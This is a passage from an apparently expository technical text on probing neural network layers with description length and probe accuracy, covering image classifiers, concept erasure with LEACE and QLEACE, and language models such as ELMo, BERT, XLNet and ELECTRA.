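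### Switching probes as labels accumulate

The best probe also changes with the amount of data, as the best network did for Blier and Ollivier, so a researcher who fixes one probe in advance may favour the layers that suit it. Li and colleagues address this with readout model switching, which runs many probes at once and combines their predictions. Each probe has a weight, and for each new label the method does the following:

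1. It takes a small share of the total weight and redistributes it equally among all the probes.
2. It averages the probes' predictions according to their weights, and adds the codelength of the true label under this average to the total.
3. It multiplies each probe's weight by the probability that the probe gave to the true label, and rescales the weights to add up to one.
4. It trains every probe further, with the new label included.

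Without the first step, this would be an ordinary Bayesian mixture, which assumes that a single probe is best for the whole dataset. Suppose a deep probe needs 500 bits more than a linear one for the first 1,000 labels. An ordinary mixture then gives it about 2^−500 times the linear probe's weight, so it has almost no influence until it has made up those 500 bits. Redistribution raises its weight, so it can gain influence without making up the full 500 bits first. Li and colleagues set the share of weight redistributed at label t to 10/t in most of their experiments, which is 1 percent at label 1,000. They combined 4,608 probes: eight designs, from linear to seven hidden layers, with 576 training settings each. Switching to a particular probe at label 1,000 adds about 19 bits to the description length.

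Switching between probes adds few bits in total. By Li and colleagues' bound, the code for 50,000 labels is at most about 257 bits longer than it would be if the best sequence of probes with up to ten switches were known in advance. Li and colleagues also bound the number of bits added by learning the probes' parameters, but they acknowledge that this proof relies on assumptions that neural networks don't satisfy.

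Li and colleagues ranked six image encoders, pretrained networks that turn a picture into a vector, on each of 19 classification datasets and averaged the ranks. A ResNet-50 trained on labelled images came third by the accuracy of linear probes, fifth when deeper probes were allowed, and sixth by description length. These changes in position are limited evidence that the methods disagree, because average ranks had to differ by more than 1.894 to be statistically significant, and the four lowest encoders were closer together than that under all three methods.

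One clear difference was between two versions of the ViT-B/16 network. The version trained without labels, using a method called DINO, had an average rank of 1.89 by description length, against 4.16 for the version trained with labels. The paper also concludes that BYOL, another label-free method, outperformed the two methods it was compared with on ResNet-50, but those differences were 1.89 and 1.68, both below the threshold.

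The preferred probe depended mainly on the kind of dataset. For everyday photographs, it usually had at most one hidden layer. For tasks such as counting objects or judging distance and orientation, it mostly had three or more. So a feature may score poorly with a linear probe partly because of the kind of feature it is.

The ranking of methods also changed at large sample sizes. On ImageNet, a simple probe on frozen BYOL representations was sufficient until about 800,000 images, when fine-tuning the whole encoder began to give better results. On PatchCamelyon, a dataset of tissue images unlike the encoder's training data, a network trained from scratch overtook a linear probe on the frozen encoder after about 150,000 examples.

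The order of the examples mattered much less. Over five random orders of the CIFAR-100 dataset, one encoder's codelength averaged 55,906 with a standard deviation of 134, while the codelengths of the encoders ranked just above and below it differed from its own by about 5,000.

Li and colleagues compared whole encoders and did not report comparing layers within a network. Their method would work on layers unchanged, since each layer also produces a vector for every input, but it removes only the dependence on a single choice of probe. The codelength is still the area under the loss curve up to n examples, so the ranking of layers can still change with n. Averaging ranks over datasets also mixes sample sizes, which ranged from 2,040 to 663,552 examples.

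### Why the sample size belongs in the question

A ranking that changes with n isn't necessarily flawed. Grünwald defends preferring simple models in small samples as a strategy, not as a belief that the world is simple. If we fit polynomials to noisy data from an exponential curve, MDL selects a higher degree as the sample grows, because justifying the extra terms takes more data. Similarly, learning layer B's decoder saves more bits than it uses with 10,000 labels, but not with 2,000.

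Immer and colleagues argue that language researchers value pretrained representations mainly because models built on them need fewer labelled examples. Someone with 500 labelled examples has little use for a layer that becomes the best only at 100,000. Whitney and colleagues partly agree. They say that probe loss may be the right measure if only a fixed set of data will ever be available, and mutual information if data are unlimited and free.

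The defence is weaker for studies that aim to describe a network. Voita and Titov's experiments use as many part-of-speech labels as the training set contains, and nothing about the network makes that the right number. A single codelength can support the claim that one layer gives a shorter description of those labels, but not the claim that the layer makes parts of speech easier to read in general.

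*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) surveys common probing datasets and finds that most have more than enough examples for comparisons involving models such as BERT. A difference between layers at the full sample size is therefore reliable, but it may still reverse at a smaller size.

A probing study should therefore publish the whole loss-data curve for each layer. Readers can then work out the probe loss and approximate codelength at any sample size up to the largest one tested, and the SDL for any tolerance that the probe reached. The study should also report n and split the codelength into its model and data parts. For example, layers A and B might both take 1,400 bits at 4,000 labels, with A using 200 bits for the model and 1,200 for the data, and B using 1,000 and 400. Readers need the separate parts to see that B will be ahead with more data.

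Forecasts from the two parts are rough because they treat the model part and the data part per token as fixed, and neither is. Finzi and colleagues expect that, with unlimited computing power, the model part typically grows with the dataset while the data part per token falls. A curve also can't rule out a crossing beyond its last point. With only 1,000 labels, the probe on layer B would still do no better than chance, and its curve would give no sign that it would soon overtake the probe on layer A.

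If one layer's loss curve is lower at every sample size tested, that layer also has the shorter description throughout the range, so the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of n or tolerance. For example, Whitney and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 network's representation needed less data than the raw pixels to reach any given loss. When the curves cross, the study should report where the losses cross and where the codelengths cross, since these points can be thousands of labels apart.

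## Layer-by-layer results in image classifiers

Most layer-by-layer studies of image classifiers report the error of one kind of probe at one sample size. Alain and Bengio began this work by training linear probes on ResNet-50, a network already trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. It has 16 residual blocks, each with its own skip connection. Each block outputs a stack of grids called channels. Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over its height and width, leaving one number per channel.

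| Position | Channels | Probe error at the first block | Probe error at the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 | |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Random guessing gives an error of 0.999. The error falls at every block except the eighth, where it rises by 0.01. Alain and Bengio found this nearly steady decline surprising because training only puts pressure on the last layer to make the classes linearly separable.

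Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on class information from the final error rate. With 1,000 equally common classes, 69 percent accuracy requires the network's output to contain at least 6.0 of the 9.97 bits of class information. By the data processing inequality, the photographs contain at least as much, though the probe at the input could use almost none of it.

The error of 0.99 at the input exaggerates the contrast because pooling left that probe with only three numbers per picture, one for each colour channel, instead of 150,528 pixel values. The data processing inequality also does not apply to the pooled outputs, because a block's pooled output is not a function of the previous block's pooled output. Even an ideal probe could therefore have a lower error at a later block.

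### Layer width as a confound

In ResNet-50, deeper blocks have more channels, so their probes have more inputs. The first block's probe has about 256,000 weights and the last block's has about two million. Some of the improvement with depth might therefore come from having more channels.

A rough check against the table shows that width can't be the main reason the error falls. The error falls by 0.63 between block 1 and block 16, and 0.53 of that happens between blocks with the same number of channels. The first two doublings in width hardly change the error. The third, from block 13 to block 14, coincides with a drop of 0.10, which may come from the extra channels, the block's computation or both.

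For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio used a random subset of 1,000 activations at each layer. This kept a quarter of the smallest layer, which had about 4,000 activations, but only 0.2 percent of a layer with 426,320. Random sampling favours layers that spread class information over many units, because the sample will probably miss information held in only a few. Alain and Bengio acknowledged that they had no simple, fair solution, but thought the layers were still relatively comparable because 13 of the 17 had more than 100,000 activations.

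A layer's activations may vary in far fewer directions than it has units, so even the full number of units can mislead. Spiridonov and colleagues encountered this problem when studying how much of a layer's input a linear decoder can recover. They count the directions that contain 98 percent of the variance in the input patches, divide by the number of output channels, and call the ratio effective compression.

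Four convolutions in one stage of ResNet-50 each turn 1,152 numbers into 128, but the decoder recovered 52, 85, 52 and 38 percent of the variance in their inputs. Their effective compression was 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, respectively, and the layer with the best recovery had the input that varied in the fewest directions. Across ResNet-50 as a whole, depth did not significantly predict recovery. Effective compression significantly predicted it in all eight networks that had enough layers to test, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.91. These results concern a layer's own input and not the class, but they suggest that probing studies should report how many directions a layer uses as well as how many units it has.

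### What untrained layers can do

Probe error can fall with depth even in an untrained network. Alain and Bengio showed this with a small MNIST digit classifier that had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. They placed probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step. With random weights, the error fell from 8 percent at the input to 2 percent in the later layers, and the first ReLU produced the largest drop.

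Random weights contain no knowledge of digits, but they produce many different nonlinear functions of the pixels, which a linear probe can combine. Random layers therefore reduce the probe's family gap. After training, the error fell from nearly every layer to the next.

Attributing a result to training therefore requires a baseline with the same architecture and random weights. Spiridonov and colleagues made this comparison for how much of the input could be recovered, randomising one layer at a time and leaving that layer's input unchanged. In 10 of 13 trained networks, the trained weights preserved slightly less of the input on average than random weights did. As a share of variance, the differences ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

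In the last layer of a VGG16 network, the decoder recovered 98 percent of the variance when the network had been trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but only 75 percent when it had been trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Averaged over all layers, the gap between the two networks was 0.124 with trained weights and 0.123 in the random-weight baseline. The gap therefore came from the activations that reached each layer, rather than from the second network's layers having learned to discard more.

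### Features the network does not output

Alain and Bengio found steady improvement across layers when probing for the class, which the network was trained to predict. Probes for other features can do best at earlier layers. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) uses probes to predict the distance between the camera and objects in indoor scenes from the layers of a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them as tokens. The linear probe's average error was lowest at layer 8 of 12, at 0.875 metres, and rose to 0.99 metres by layer 12.

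The baseline with random weights had an error of about 1.07 metres, so the best trained layer improved on it by about 18 percent (the paper gives 23). The untrained network probably does this well because the tokens include their position in the picture, and things at the bottom of an indoor photograph are usually closer to the camera.

A larger probe, with 257 times as many parameters, did worse. Its lowest error was 0.92 metres, at layer 6, and its error at layer 12 was 1.26 metres, worse than the random baseline. The paper infers that the network stores distance in a mainly linear form. That may be true, but a nonlinear probe of this size can closely approximate any linear one, so it should have at least as much usable information available. It scored poorly because it overfit during training, which isn't enough to determine how the layer stores distance.

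*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) warns against reading such curves as a history of what the network does. It studies vision transformers that count objects and give their answer from one special token. By the middle layers, a linear probe on that token could identify the count with about 90 percent accuracy, but replacing the token's vector at that stage did not change the answer. The tokens for the objects did influence the answer in the middle layers, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes could read the count well from the object tokens, but these tokens no longer influenced the answer.

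### A complexity score for 10,000 features

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet-50, rather than using human labels, and scored each by how early in the network's layers a linear probe could decode it.

To find them, Fel and colleagues took the activations of the penultimate layer, which has 2,048 channels at each of 49 positions, for all 1.2 million ImageNet training pictures. This gave about 58 million vectors. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table of activations A as a product:

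A ≈ ZD, with no negative entries in Z or D

Each row of D is a direction in the layer, and Z records how strongly each direction is present in each vector. They chose ten directions per class, or 10,000 in all, about five times the number of channels. When they replaced the activations with ZD, more than 99 percent of the network's predictions stayed the same. For a new picture, they kept D fixed and found the strengths by a least-squares fit. The probe has to predict one such strength, z.

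The complexity of a feature is

K(z, x) = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z)

where x is the picture, f_ℓ(x) is the representation at layer ℓ, and the sum runs over all n layers. I_V is usable information for the linear-regression reader described earlier, and here it equals Var(z) × R² in nats. If z has a variance of 1, K is simply one minus the average R² over the layers.

Suppose a network has ten layers. A feature with an R² of 0.9 at every layer has a complexity of 0.1. Another feature has an R² of zero in the first eight layers, 0.5 in the ninth and 1 in the tenth, so its complexity is 0.85. (One sentence in the paper's main text has the scale backwards, but the appendix has it right.)

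K measures how late a feature becomes readable but does not account for the size of the decoder. Two features with the same R² at every layer get the same K, even if a probe can read one from a single unit but needs a thousand units to read the other. Their codelengths would usually differ.

K correctly measures the computation a feature requires only if each layer makes the feature as easy to decode with a linear probe as any network of that depth could. Fel and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a trained classifier, which has to make its classes linearly separable by the end of the network, but say it clearly fails early in training. Even in a trained classifier, a layer might store a feature in a form that suits the next layer but not a linear probe, and K would then be too high.

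### Simple, complex and important features

To see what the scores meant, Fel and colleagues grouped the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 of them. The simplest features included the colours of grass and sky, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features related to people were in the middle, although ImageNet has no class for people. Features for insect legs and whiskers were the most complex, and those for ears and curves also ranked high.

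They then compared the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features at each block, using a measure of similarity between sets of activations. From about the third block onwards, the skip connections carried nearly all the information for the simple features, which changed little after that. The complex features took shape gradually, through both the skip connections and the layers they bypass. Features that become readable in later layers also tended to become readable later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5.

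In the penultimate layer, the score for each class is approximately a weighted sum of the feature strengths. Fel and colleagues define a feature's importance as the average size of its contribution to that score. Importance had no clear relation to complexity after one epoch, but after 90 epochs the important features were mostly simple.

The scale of a feature's values could account for part of that relation. Usable information here is proportional to the variance of z, and importance also grows with the size of z, so a feature with larger values would tend to look both simpler and more important. Fel and colleagues expect the variance to be close to 1, or lower, because of the network's internal normalisation, but only standardising every feature would remove the effect. They also note that frequent features tend to be more important.

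Most surprisingly, Fel and colleagues found that the complexity of the top 1 percent of features by importance fell during training, while the average over all features rose quickly and then levelled off. They compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers. But they extracted a new set of 10,000 features at each epoch, so the top 1 percent may not have been the same features throughout. Individual features may have become simpler, or simple features may have replaced complex ones at the top.

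Most complex features had little importance individually, but accuracy dropped noticeably as Fel and colleagues removed more and more of them. Complex features also changed more than simple ones when noise was added to the image, and the network stored them less redundantly. All these results come from a single trained network, so they might differ for other architectures.

### The rest of the network as the reader

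In the Chalmers University of Technology master's thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Information Theory and Geometry*, Cheong (2025) measured usable information at every main stage of two convolutional networks. After each training epoch, Cheong froze the layers up to a given stage, trained a fresh copy of the layers above it, and used this copy instead of a linear probe.

With this choice of family, usable information cannot rise with depth, because a reader at layer 1 can apply the network's own layer 2 and then the best reader for layer 2. In the same network, usable information can therefore rise with depth for linear probes and fall for this family.

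In the larger of the two networks, the input and the first two layers soon reached 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten classes, on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Yet this network classified only 75.3 percent of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. The figures were high because Cheong measured each reader's loss on the same pictures used to train it. Even for the test pictures, Cheong trained a new reader on the test labels. A reader that can memorise those labels gets a loss near zero, whatever the labels mean.

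Cheong also trained readers to predict arbitrary labels, which serves as a control. These labels were made by numbering the pictures within each class and using the digits of that number. At the input and the first two layers of the larger network, the readers also reached about 3.32 bits for these labels, so a high figure for the real classes at those layers is not evidence of anything about those classes.

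The third layer is more informative. Its reader is a linear map with 2,570 parameters, which could learn a lot about the real labels but little about the arbitrary ones. The reader also did clearly better on the training images than on the test images, in line with the network's own accuracy. Cheong acknowledges that the definition calls for expected loss over a wider distribution of images. An online code would have avoided this problem by scoring each label before training on it.

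Layer width also affects these results. On CIFAR-10, the larger network's three layers contain 16,384, 8,192 and 4,096 numbers, and the smaller network's contain 1,600, 288 and 64. Arbitrary labels were generally harder for readers to learn from the smaller network. But the smaller network's second layer behaved very differently on the two datasets despite having 288 numbers on both, so Cheong concludes that width can't fully explain the results.

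Some studies still try to estimate mutual information directly. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability Through Conductance-Based Information Plane Analysis* (2024) found very low estimates of class information in the first three layers of VGG16 and ResNet-50. The estimates peaked at layers 7, 8 and 10 of VGG16 and at layers 14 to 16 of ResNet-50. According to the paper, the decrease expected in theory does not always hold in practice. But VGG16 has no skip connections, so its true mutual information cannot rise with depth. The rise in the estimates may reflect clustering, as in the disputed experiments on small networks.

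### Codelength and probe error

Very few studies directly compare description length and probe accuracy across the layers of an image classifier. Li et al. compared the two measures for whole encoders, and Bornschein et al. computed codelengths for whole classifiers. Fel et al. and Cheong measured usable information at many layers, but that measure doesn't account for how hard the decoder is to learn.

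The closest comparison is an earlier experiment by Whitney and colleagues on MNIST digits. The last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 did better than the raw pixels on both measures, but the experiment did not include the layers in between.

The two measures are most likely to disagree about layers with similar errors and different widths. Blocks 7 and 8 of ResNet-50 had errors of 0.76 and 0.77, but block 8 has twice as many channels. With limited labels, block 7 would probably have a clearly shorter codelength, because its probe has fewer weights. Alain and Bengio's figures aren't enough to test this, since calculating a codelength requires losses at several sample sizes.

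### Erasing simple class information from pictures

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, used description length to study how the form of class information affects learning. They edited the input images, trained whole classifiers on them and computed the online codelength, following Voita and Titov. They did not edit or probe hidden layers. They built on evidence that networks first learn from simple statistics, such as the average image in each class, and only later from more complicated patterns.

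Linear erasure gives every class the same average picture. The method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), does this with the smallest possible change to the data. Afterwards no linear classifier can beat one that ignores the picture, for the following reason:

1. A linear classifier's average scores for the pictures in a class depend only on the average picture in that class.
2. All classes now have the same average picture, so the average scores are the same for every class.
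3. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so replacing the scores with their average cannot increase the expected loss.
4. A classifier that always gives those average scores ignores the picture, and it does at least as well as the original.

A quadratic classifier can also use the squares and pairwise products of pixel values. Quadratic erasure therefore has to equalise the variances and covariances of the classes as well as their averages. Quirke and Belrose derived a method for this, QLEACE, which applies a different transformation to each class.

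### How an eraser can add information

QLEACE chooses the transformation by the label, so the edited picture can reveal the label in a new way. Suppose two classes are equally common and each picture is a single number. In class A, the number is 0 three quarters of the time, and otherwise 2 or −2 with equal probability. In class B, it is 2 or −2 equally often. Both classes have a mean of 0, but their standard deviations are 1 and 2. The number gives 0.55 bits of information about the class, since 0 occurs only in class A and the other values occur in both.

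QLEACE brings both standard deviations to 1.5 by multiplying the numbers in class A by 1.5 and those in class B by 0.75. Class A now has the values 0, 3 and −3, and class B has 1.5 and −1.5. A quadratic classifier can do no better than chance, but the two classes no longer share any values, so the edited number carries the full bit of information about the class. Erasure has therefore increased the mutual information.

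With real images, the leak is less obvious. Pixel values lie between fixed limits, so the original images all fit inside one high-dimensional box. QLEACE stretches and tilts this box differently for each class, and a flexible enough network can learn to recognise the resulting shapes.

This doesn't violate the data processing inequality. The eraser receives the label directly, so the correct chain is

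Y → (X, Y) → X′

where X is the original picture, X′ is the edited picture and Y is its class. The pair in the middle holds all the information about the class, so the theorem allows X′ to hold any amount up to H(Y). A low loss on such pictures is also no use for classifying new ones, because nobody can apply the eraser without already knowing the class.

A variant called ALF-QLEACE avoids the leak by applying the same transformation to every picture. It first performs linear erasure, then removes the directions in which the class covariances differ most. Quirke and Belrose use labels to choose those directions, but how a picture is transformed doesn't depend on its own label. The data processing inequality therefore applies, as it does to trained weights. However, some quadratic information remains.

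They also tried adjusting the pictures directly by gradient descent to equalise the averages and covariances while staying close to the originals. These adjustments depend on each picture's class, so the theorem does not rule out a leak of class information, but no network appeared to use one.

### Results by architecture

Quirke and Belrose trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and, for the simpler architectures, on two other image datasets. The table shows online codelengths, averaged over five seeds, for CIFAR-10 images with every pixel rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A lower codelength means the classes were easier to learn.

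| Network | Unedited | Linear erasure | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient method | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (early convolutional) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (modern convolutional) | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 (vision transformer) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

In this table, linear erasure lengthened the code by 19 percent for the fully connected network, 17 percent for LeNet, and 2 percent for ConvNeXt. The ConvNeXt increase is within the reported error, yet Quirke and Belrose describe the effect of erasure as consistent and roughly equal across architectures. In other experiments, making networks wider than about 500 to 1,000 units did not shorten the code, with or without linear erasure.

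QLEACE lengthened the code by 60 percent for the fully connected network but shortened it by 67 percent for ConvNeXt. Quirke and Belrose call this shortening "backfiring" and attribute it to the leaked class information. On one of the other datasets, QLEACE backfired for all the fully connected networks with two or three layers, so simple networks can sometimes find the leak too. The edited CIFAR-10 pictures have the same mutual information with their classes whichever network learns from them, so the gap between 11.41 and 1.67 reflects how well each network can find and use that information.

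ALF-QLEACE, the approximate method, begins with linear erasure and then removes more, yet on images without pixel rescaling it usually lengthened the code less than linear erasure alone. Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing the directions with the most variance helps training, much as adding altered copies of images does. With rescaling, ALF-QLEACE gave a longer code than linear erasure for the fully connected network and LeNet, but still gave a shorter one for ConvNeXt and Swin.

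Swin also shows that a lower final loss can come with a longer description length. On pictures edited with QLEACE, its loss stayed high for about 16 epochs and then fell sharply, ending below the loss on unedited pictures. Its codelength was still longer, 9.08 against 8.18 for unedited pictures, because the online code includes the losses from before the network learned to use the leak.

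## Layer-by-layer results in language models

Direct comparisons of codelength and probe accuracy across layers are easier to find for language models than for image classifiers. Voita and Titov compared the two measures in ELMo by training probes on each of its layers. Each probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and predicted either real part-of-speech tags or the random tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task. The table gives accuracies in percent and codelengths in kilobits.

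| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real | Online code, random | Variational code, real | Variational code, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

Layers 1 and 2 have almost the same accuracy on the real tags, but the online code is 20 percent longer for layer 2. The difference between the layers is therefore easier to see in codelength, although it is only 0.02 bits per tag.

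At layer 0, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, yet the random tags take 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones take 173. Voita and Titov conclude that codelength is correct here and accuracy is not, but the higher accuracy is expected because layer 0 identifies the word. The word alone determines its random tag, while its real tag can also depend on the rest of the sentence, which layer 0 does not represent. An ideal probe would therefore also predict the random tags more accurately, even though they take more bits to learn.

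The code for the random tags more than doubles in length between layers 0 and 2, as the word's identity becomes harder to learn from its vector. Voita and Titov describe the random codes as at least twice as long as the real ones, which is true at layers 1 and 2, but at layer 0 the ratio is 1.75 for the online code and 1.64 for the variational code.

### How large a probe each layer needs

The model part of the variational code is several times larger for random tags than for real ones, and splitting the online code gives a similar pattern. The variational method also removes units from the probe when describing them takes more bits than they save, so one can inspect the units that remain.

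| Layer | Tags | Activations used (of 1,024) | First hidden layer (of 1,000) | Second hidden layer (of 1,000) | Weights left, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | real | 406 | 33 | 49 | 17,000 |
| 0 | random | 427 | 214 | 137 | 127,000 |
| 1 | real | 664 | 55 | 35 | 40,000 |
| 1 | random | 824 | 272 | 260 | 307,000 |
| 2 | real | 750 | 75 | 41 | 61,000 |
| 2 | random | 815 | 308 | 481 | 421,000 |

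At every layer, the probe needs about seven times as many weights for the random tags as for the real ones. For the real tags, layer 0 has the smallest probe but the longest code, and most of the extra bits come from words whose tags the vector leaves uncertain. Layer 2 has a longer code than layer 1, probably at least partly because it needs a larger probe to reach about the same accuracy.

### Probe settings and random seeds

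Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probe designs, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of the probes were more accurate on the random tags than on the real tags, while the two narrowest were more accurate on the real tags. The online code was longer for the random tags for all ten probes.

The online codelengths for real tags hardly changed with the design, ranging from 163 to 173 kilobits at layer 0, 87 to 96 at layer 1 and 107 to 116 at layer 2. The codelengths for random tags varied much more, from 696 to 1,016 kilobits at layer 2, so Voita and Titov's description of codelength as stable across settings doesn't hold for random tags. Accuracy on real tags was higher at layer 1 than at layer 2 in all ten designs.

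The better evidence against using accuracy to compare layers is that their ranking can change with the random seed. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.48 to 97.31 percent) but less accurate with another (97.38 to 97.48 percent), where the difference was about 57 words in a test set of 56,684. The layers' codelengths stayed well apart with all five seeds.

### Comparison with a random network

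Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained layer 0 but had random matrices above it. They used seven tasks in which the probe sees only the vectors for one or two marked spans of a sentence. The table gives online codelengths in kilobits.

| Feature | Layer 0 | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 | Trained layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 216 |
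| Type of phrase | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 680 |
| Grammatical link between two words | 175 | 106 | 74 | 82 |
| Named entities (type of name) | 40 | 35 | 27 | 26 |
| Semantic roles (who did what) | 381 | 365 | 212 | 245 |
| Coreference (same person or thing) | 60 | 65 | 51 | 55 |
| Relation between two nouns | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 8.6 |

The trained layers gave a shorter online code than the random ones on all seven tasks. For parts of speech, the random network's first layer was only 2.1 percentage points less accurate than the trained network's, but its code was 53 percent longer. The random network's second layer had nearly the same codelengths as its first.

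Random matrices contain no information about grammar, but adding them on top of layer 0 shortened the description length of part-of-speech labels by 168 kilobits, or 62 percent of the reduction from the trained layer 1. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the probe receives only the vectors within the labelled span, and ELMo's upper layers add information from neighbouring words to those vectors.

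Voita and Titov say that context helps the random network at most half as much as the trained one. This holds for the compression ratio on part-of-speech tagging, which rises from 24.5 at layer 0 to 38.5 with the random layer 1 and 58.8 with the trained one. It does not hold for the number of bits saved relative to layer 0, because the random layer achieved more than half of the trained layer's saving on three of the seven tasks. On semantic roles it achieved 9 percent of that saving, and on coreference its online code was longer than layer 0's.

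The two codes don't always rank the trained layers the same way. For named entities, the online code takes 27 kilobits at layer 1 and 26 at layer 2, while the variational code takes 27 and 30. For relations between nouns, the online code is 0.2 kilobits shorter at layer 2 than at layer 1, while the variational code is 0.4 longer. Accuracy is higher at layer 2 on both tasks, which matches the online code's ranking. So the paper's statement that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all tasks holds only for the variational code.

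For coreference at layer 2, the variational code is shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8), whereas the online code is shorter for the trained network (55 kilobits against 65). The variational probe was also slightly less accurate on the trained layer, so the reversal is probably due to how that probe trained. The sizes of the pruned probes do little to distinguish the two networks. For named entities at layer 1, the trained network's probe kept 16 and 35 hidden units, and the random network's kept 18 and 36.

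### BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA

ELMo has only two layers above its word vectors. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) applied the online code to three models with twelve layers each. BERT learns by filling in masked words, XLNet by predicting words in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA by detecting words that another network has replaced. The table gives the layer with the shortest code and the length of that code in kilobits.

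| Feature | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | layer 8 (73.3) | layer 6 (79.1) | layer 8 (69.2) |
| Named entities | layer 9 (31.1) | layer 4 (33.9) | layer 6 (31.1) |
| Semantic roles | layer 7 (253.7) | layer 4 (265.5) | layer 7 (244.8) |
| Coreference | layer 9 (44.3) | layer 9 (51.1) | layer 10 (34.5) |
| Relations between nouns | layer 9 (9.4) | layer 10 (9.6) | layer 8 (8.4) |

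In all three models, the code gets shorter up to some intermediate layer and then longer again. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that XLNet concentrates linguistic knowledge in earlier layers than BERT does, and ELECTRA in deeper ones. They base this on a centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by compression:

centre = Σ ℓ × c(ℓ) / Σ c(ℓ)

Here c(ℓ) is the uniform codelength divided by the codelength at layer ℓ. For coreference, the centres from their figures are 6.1 for XLNet, 6.5 for BERT and 6.8 for ELECTRA. These values are close together because a layer that compresses nothing still scores 1, which pulls every centre towards layer 6.

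The conclusion about ELECTRA does not hold for named entities, where its best layer comes three layers before BERT's and its centre is also slightly earlier. The models differ more clearly in their last layers. For grammatical links, XLNet's codelength nearly doubles from its best layer to its last, reaching 154.1 kilobits, while BERT's rises to 101.1 and ELECTRA's to only 82.1. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that BERT and XLNet have to turn their last layers back into predictions of particular words, whereas ELECTRA's task of spotting replaced words still depends on context. The figures fit this explanation, but three models are too few to test it properly.

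These codelengths also limit how much information the early layers can have lost. A probe on BERT's layer 8 encodes the grammatical links in about 0.36 bits per label, so that layer leaves at most about that much uncertainty about the labels. By the data processing inequality, the layer 0 word vectors of the whole sentence, with their positions, leave no more uncertainty than layer 8 does. But a probe that reads only the marked words at layer 0 needs 0.92 bits per label. The information this probe doesn't use is in the other words, or in a form it can't learn to use.

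### What fine-tuning changes

Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The largest changes were at the end of XLNet, where the code for grammatical links grew from 154.1 to 362.5 kilobits. It grew from 101.1 to 114.6 kilobits at the last layer of BERT, and from 82.1 to 93.4 at the last layer of ELECTRA.

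The middle layers changed much less. At XLNet's layer 6, the code for grammatical links grew from 79.1 to 82.6 kilobits, and at layer 5, the code for named entities became slightly shorter. XLNet also changed the most in a separate comparison of how similar sentences' vectors were to each other before and after fine-tuning. In BERT and ELECTRA, fine-tuning mainly affected the top layers.

### Why mixing weights mislead

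Many earlier studies trained one probe on a weighted sum of all the layers and treated the layer with the largest weight as the most informative. Fayyaz and colleagues object that the weights also depend on the length of the vectors. If one layer's vectors are a tenth as long as another's, its weight must be ten times larger for the two layers to contribute equally.

Differences in vector length between layers matter most for XLNet, whose word vectors are far shorter at layer 0 than at its other layers. Toshniwal and colleagues concluded in 2020 that XLNet relies heavily on layer 0 for coreference. But when Fayyaz and colleagues probed each layer separately, layer 0 had the longest coreference code, at 76.6 kilobits, compared with 51.1 for the best layer.

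Both results could be right, since a layer that is poor by itself might still add something that the others lack. Rescaling the vectors before mixing them removes the effect of their lengths.

### Gender in text encoders

MDL probing has continued since then, mostly on small or specialised models. For example, *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code to probe for features of speech sounds. Layer-by-layer codelengths seem to be rare for the large decoder models behind current chatbots. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) studies encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa and the JINA embedding model that many document-search systems use, and leaves decoders to future work.

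Zakizadeh and Pilehvar probed for the gender of the person described in a short biography, using an untrained copy of each model as a baseline. In each model, the code for gender at first grew longer with depth, until the untrained copy gave a shorter code than the trained one. The trend then reversed, and the last layer gave the shortest code. The researchers describe this as the model suppressing the gender signal and then reconstructing it.

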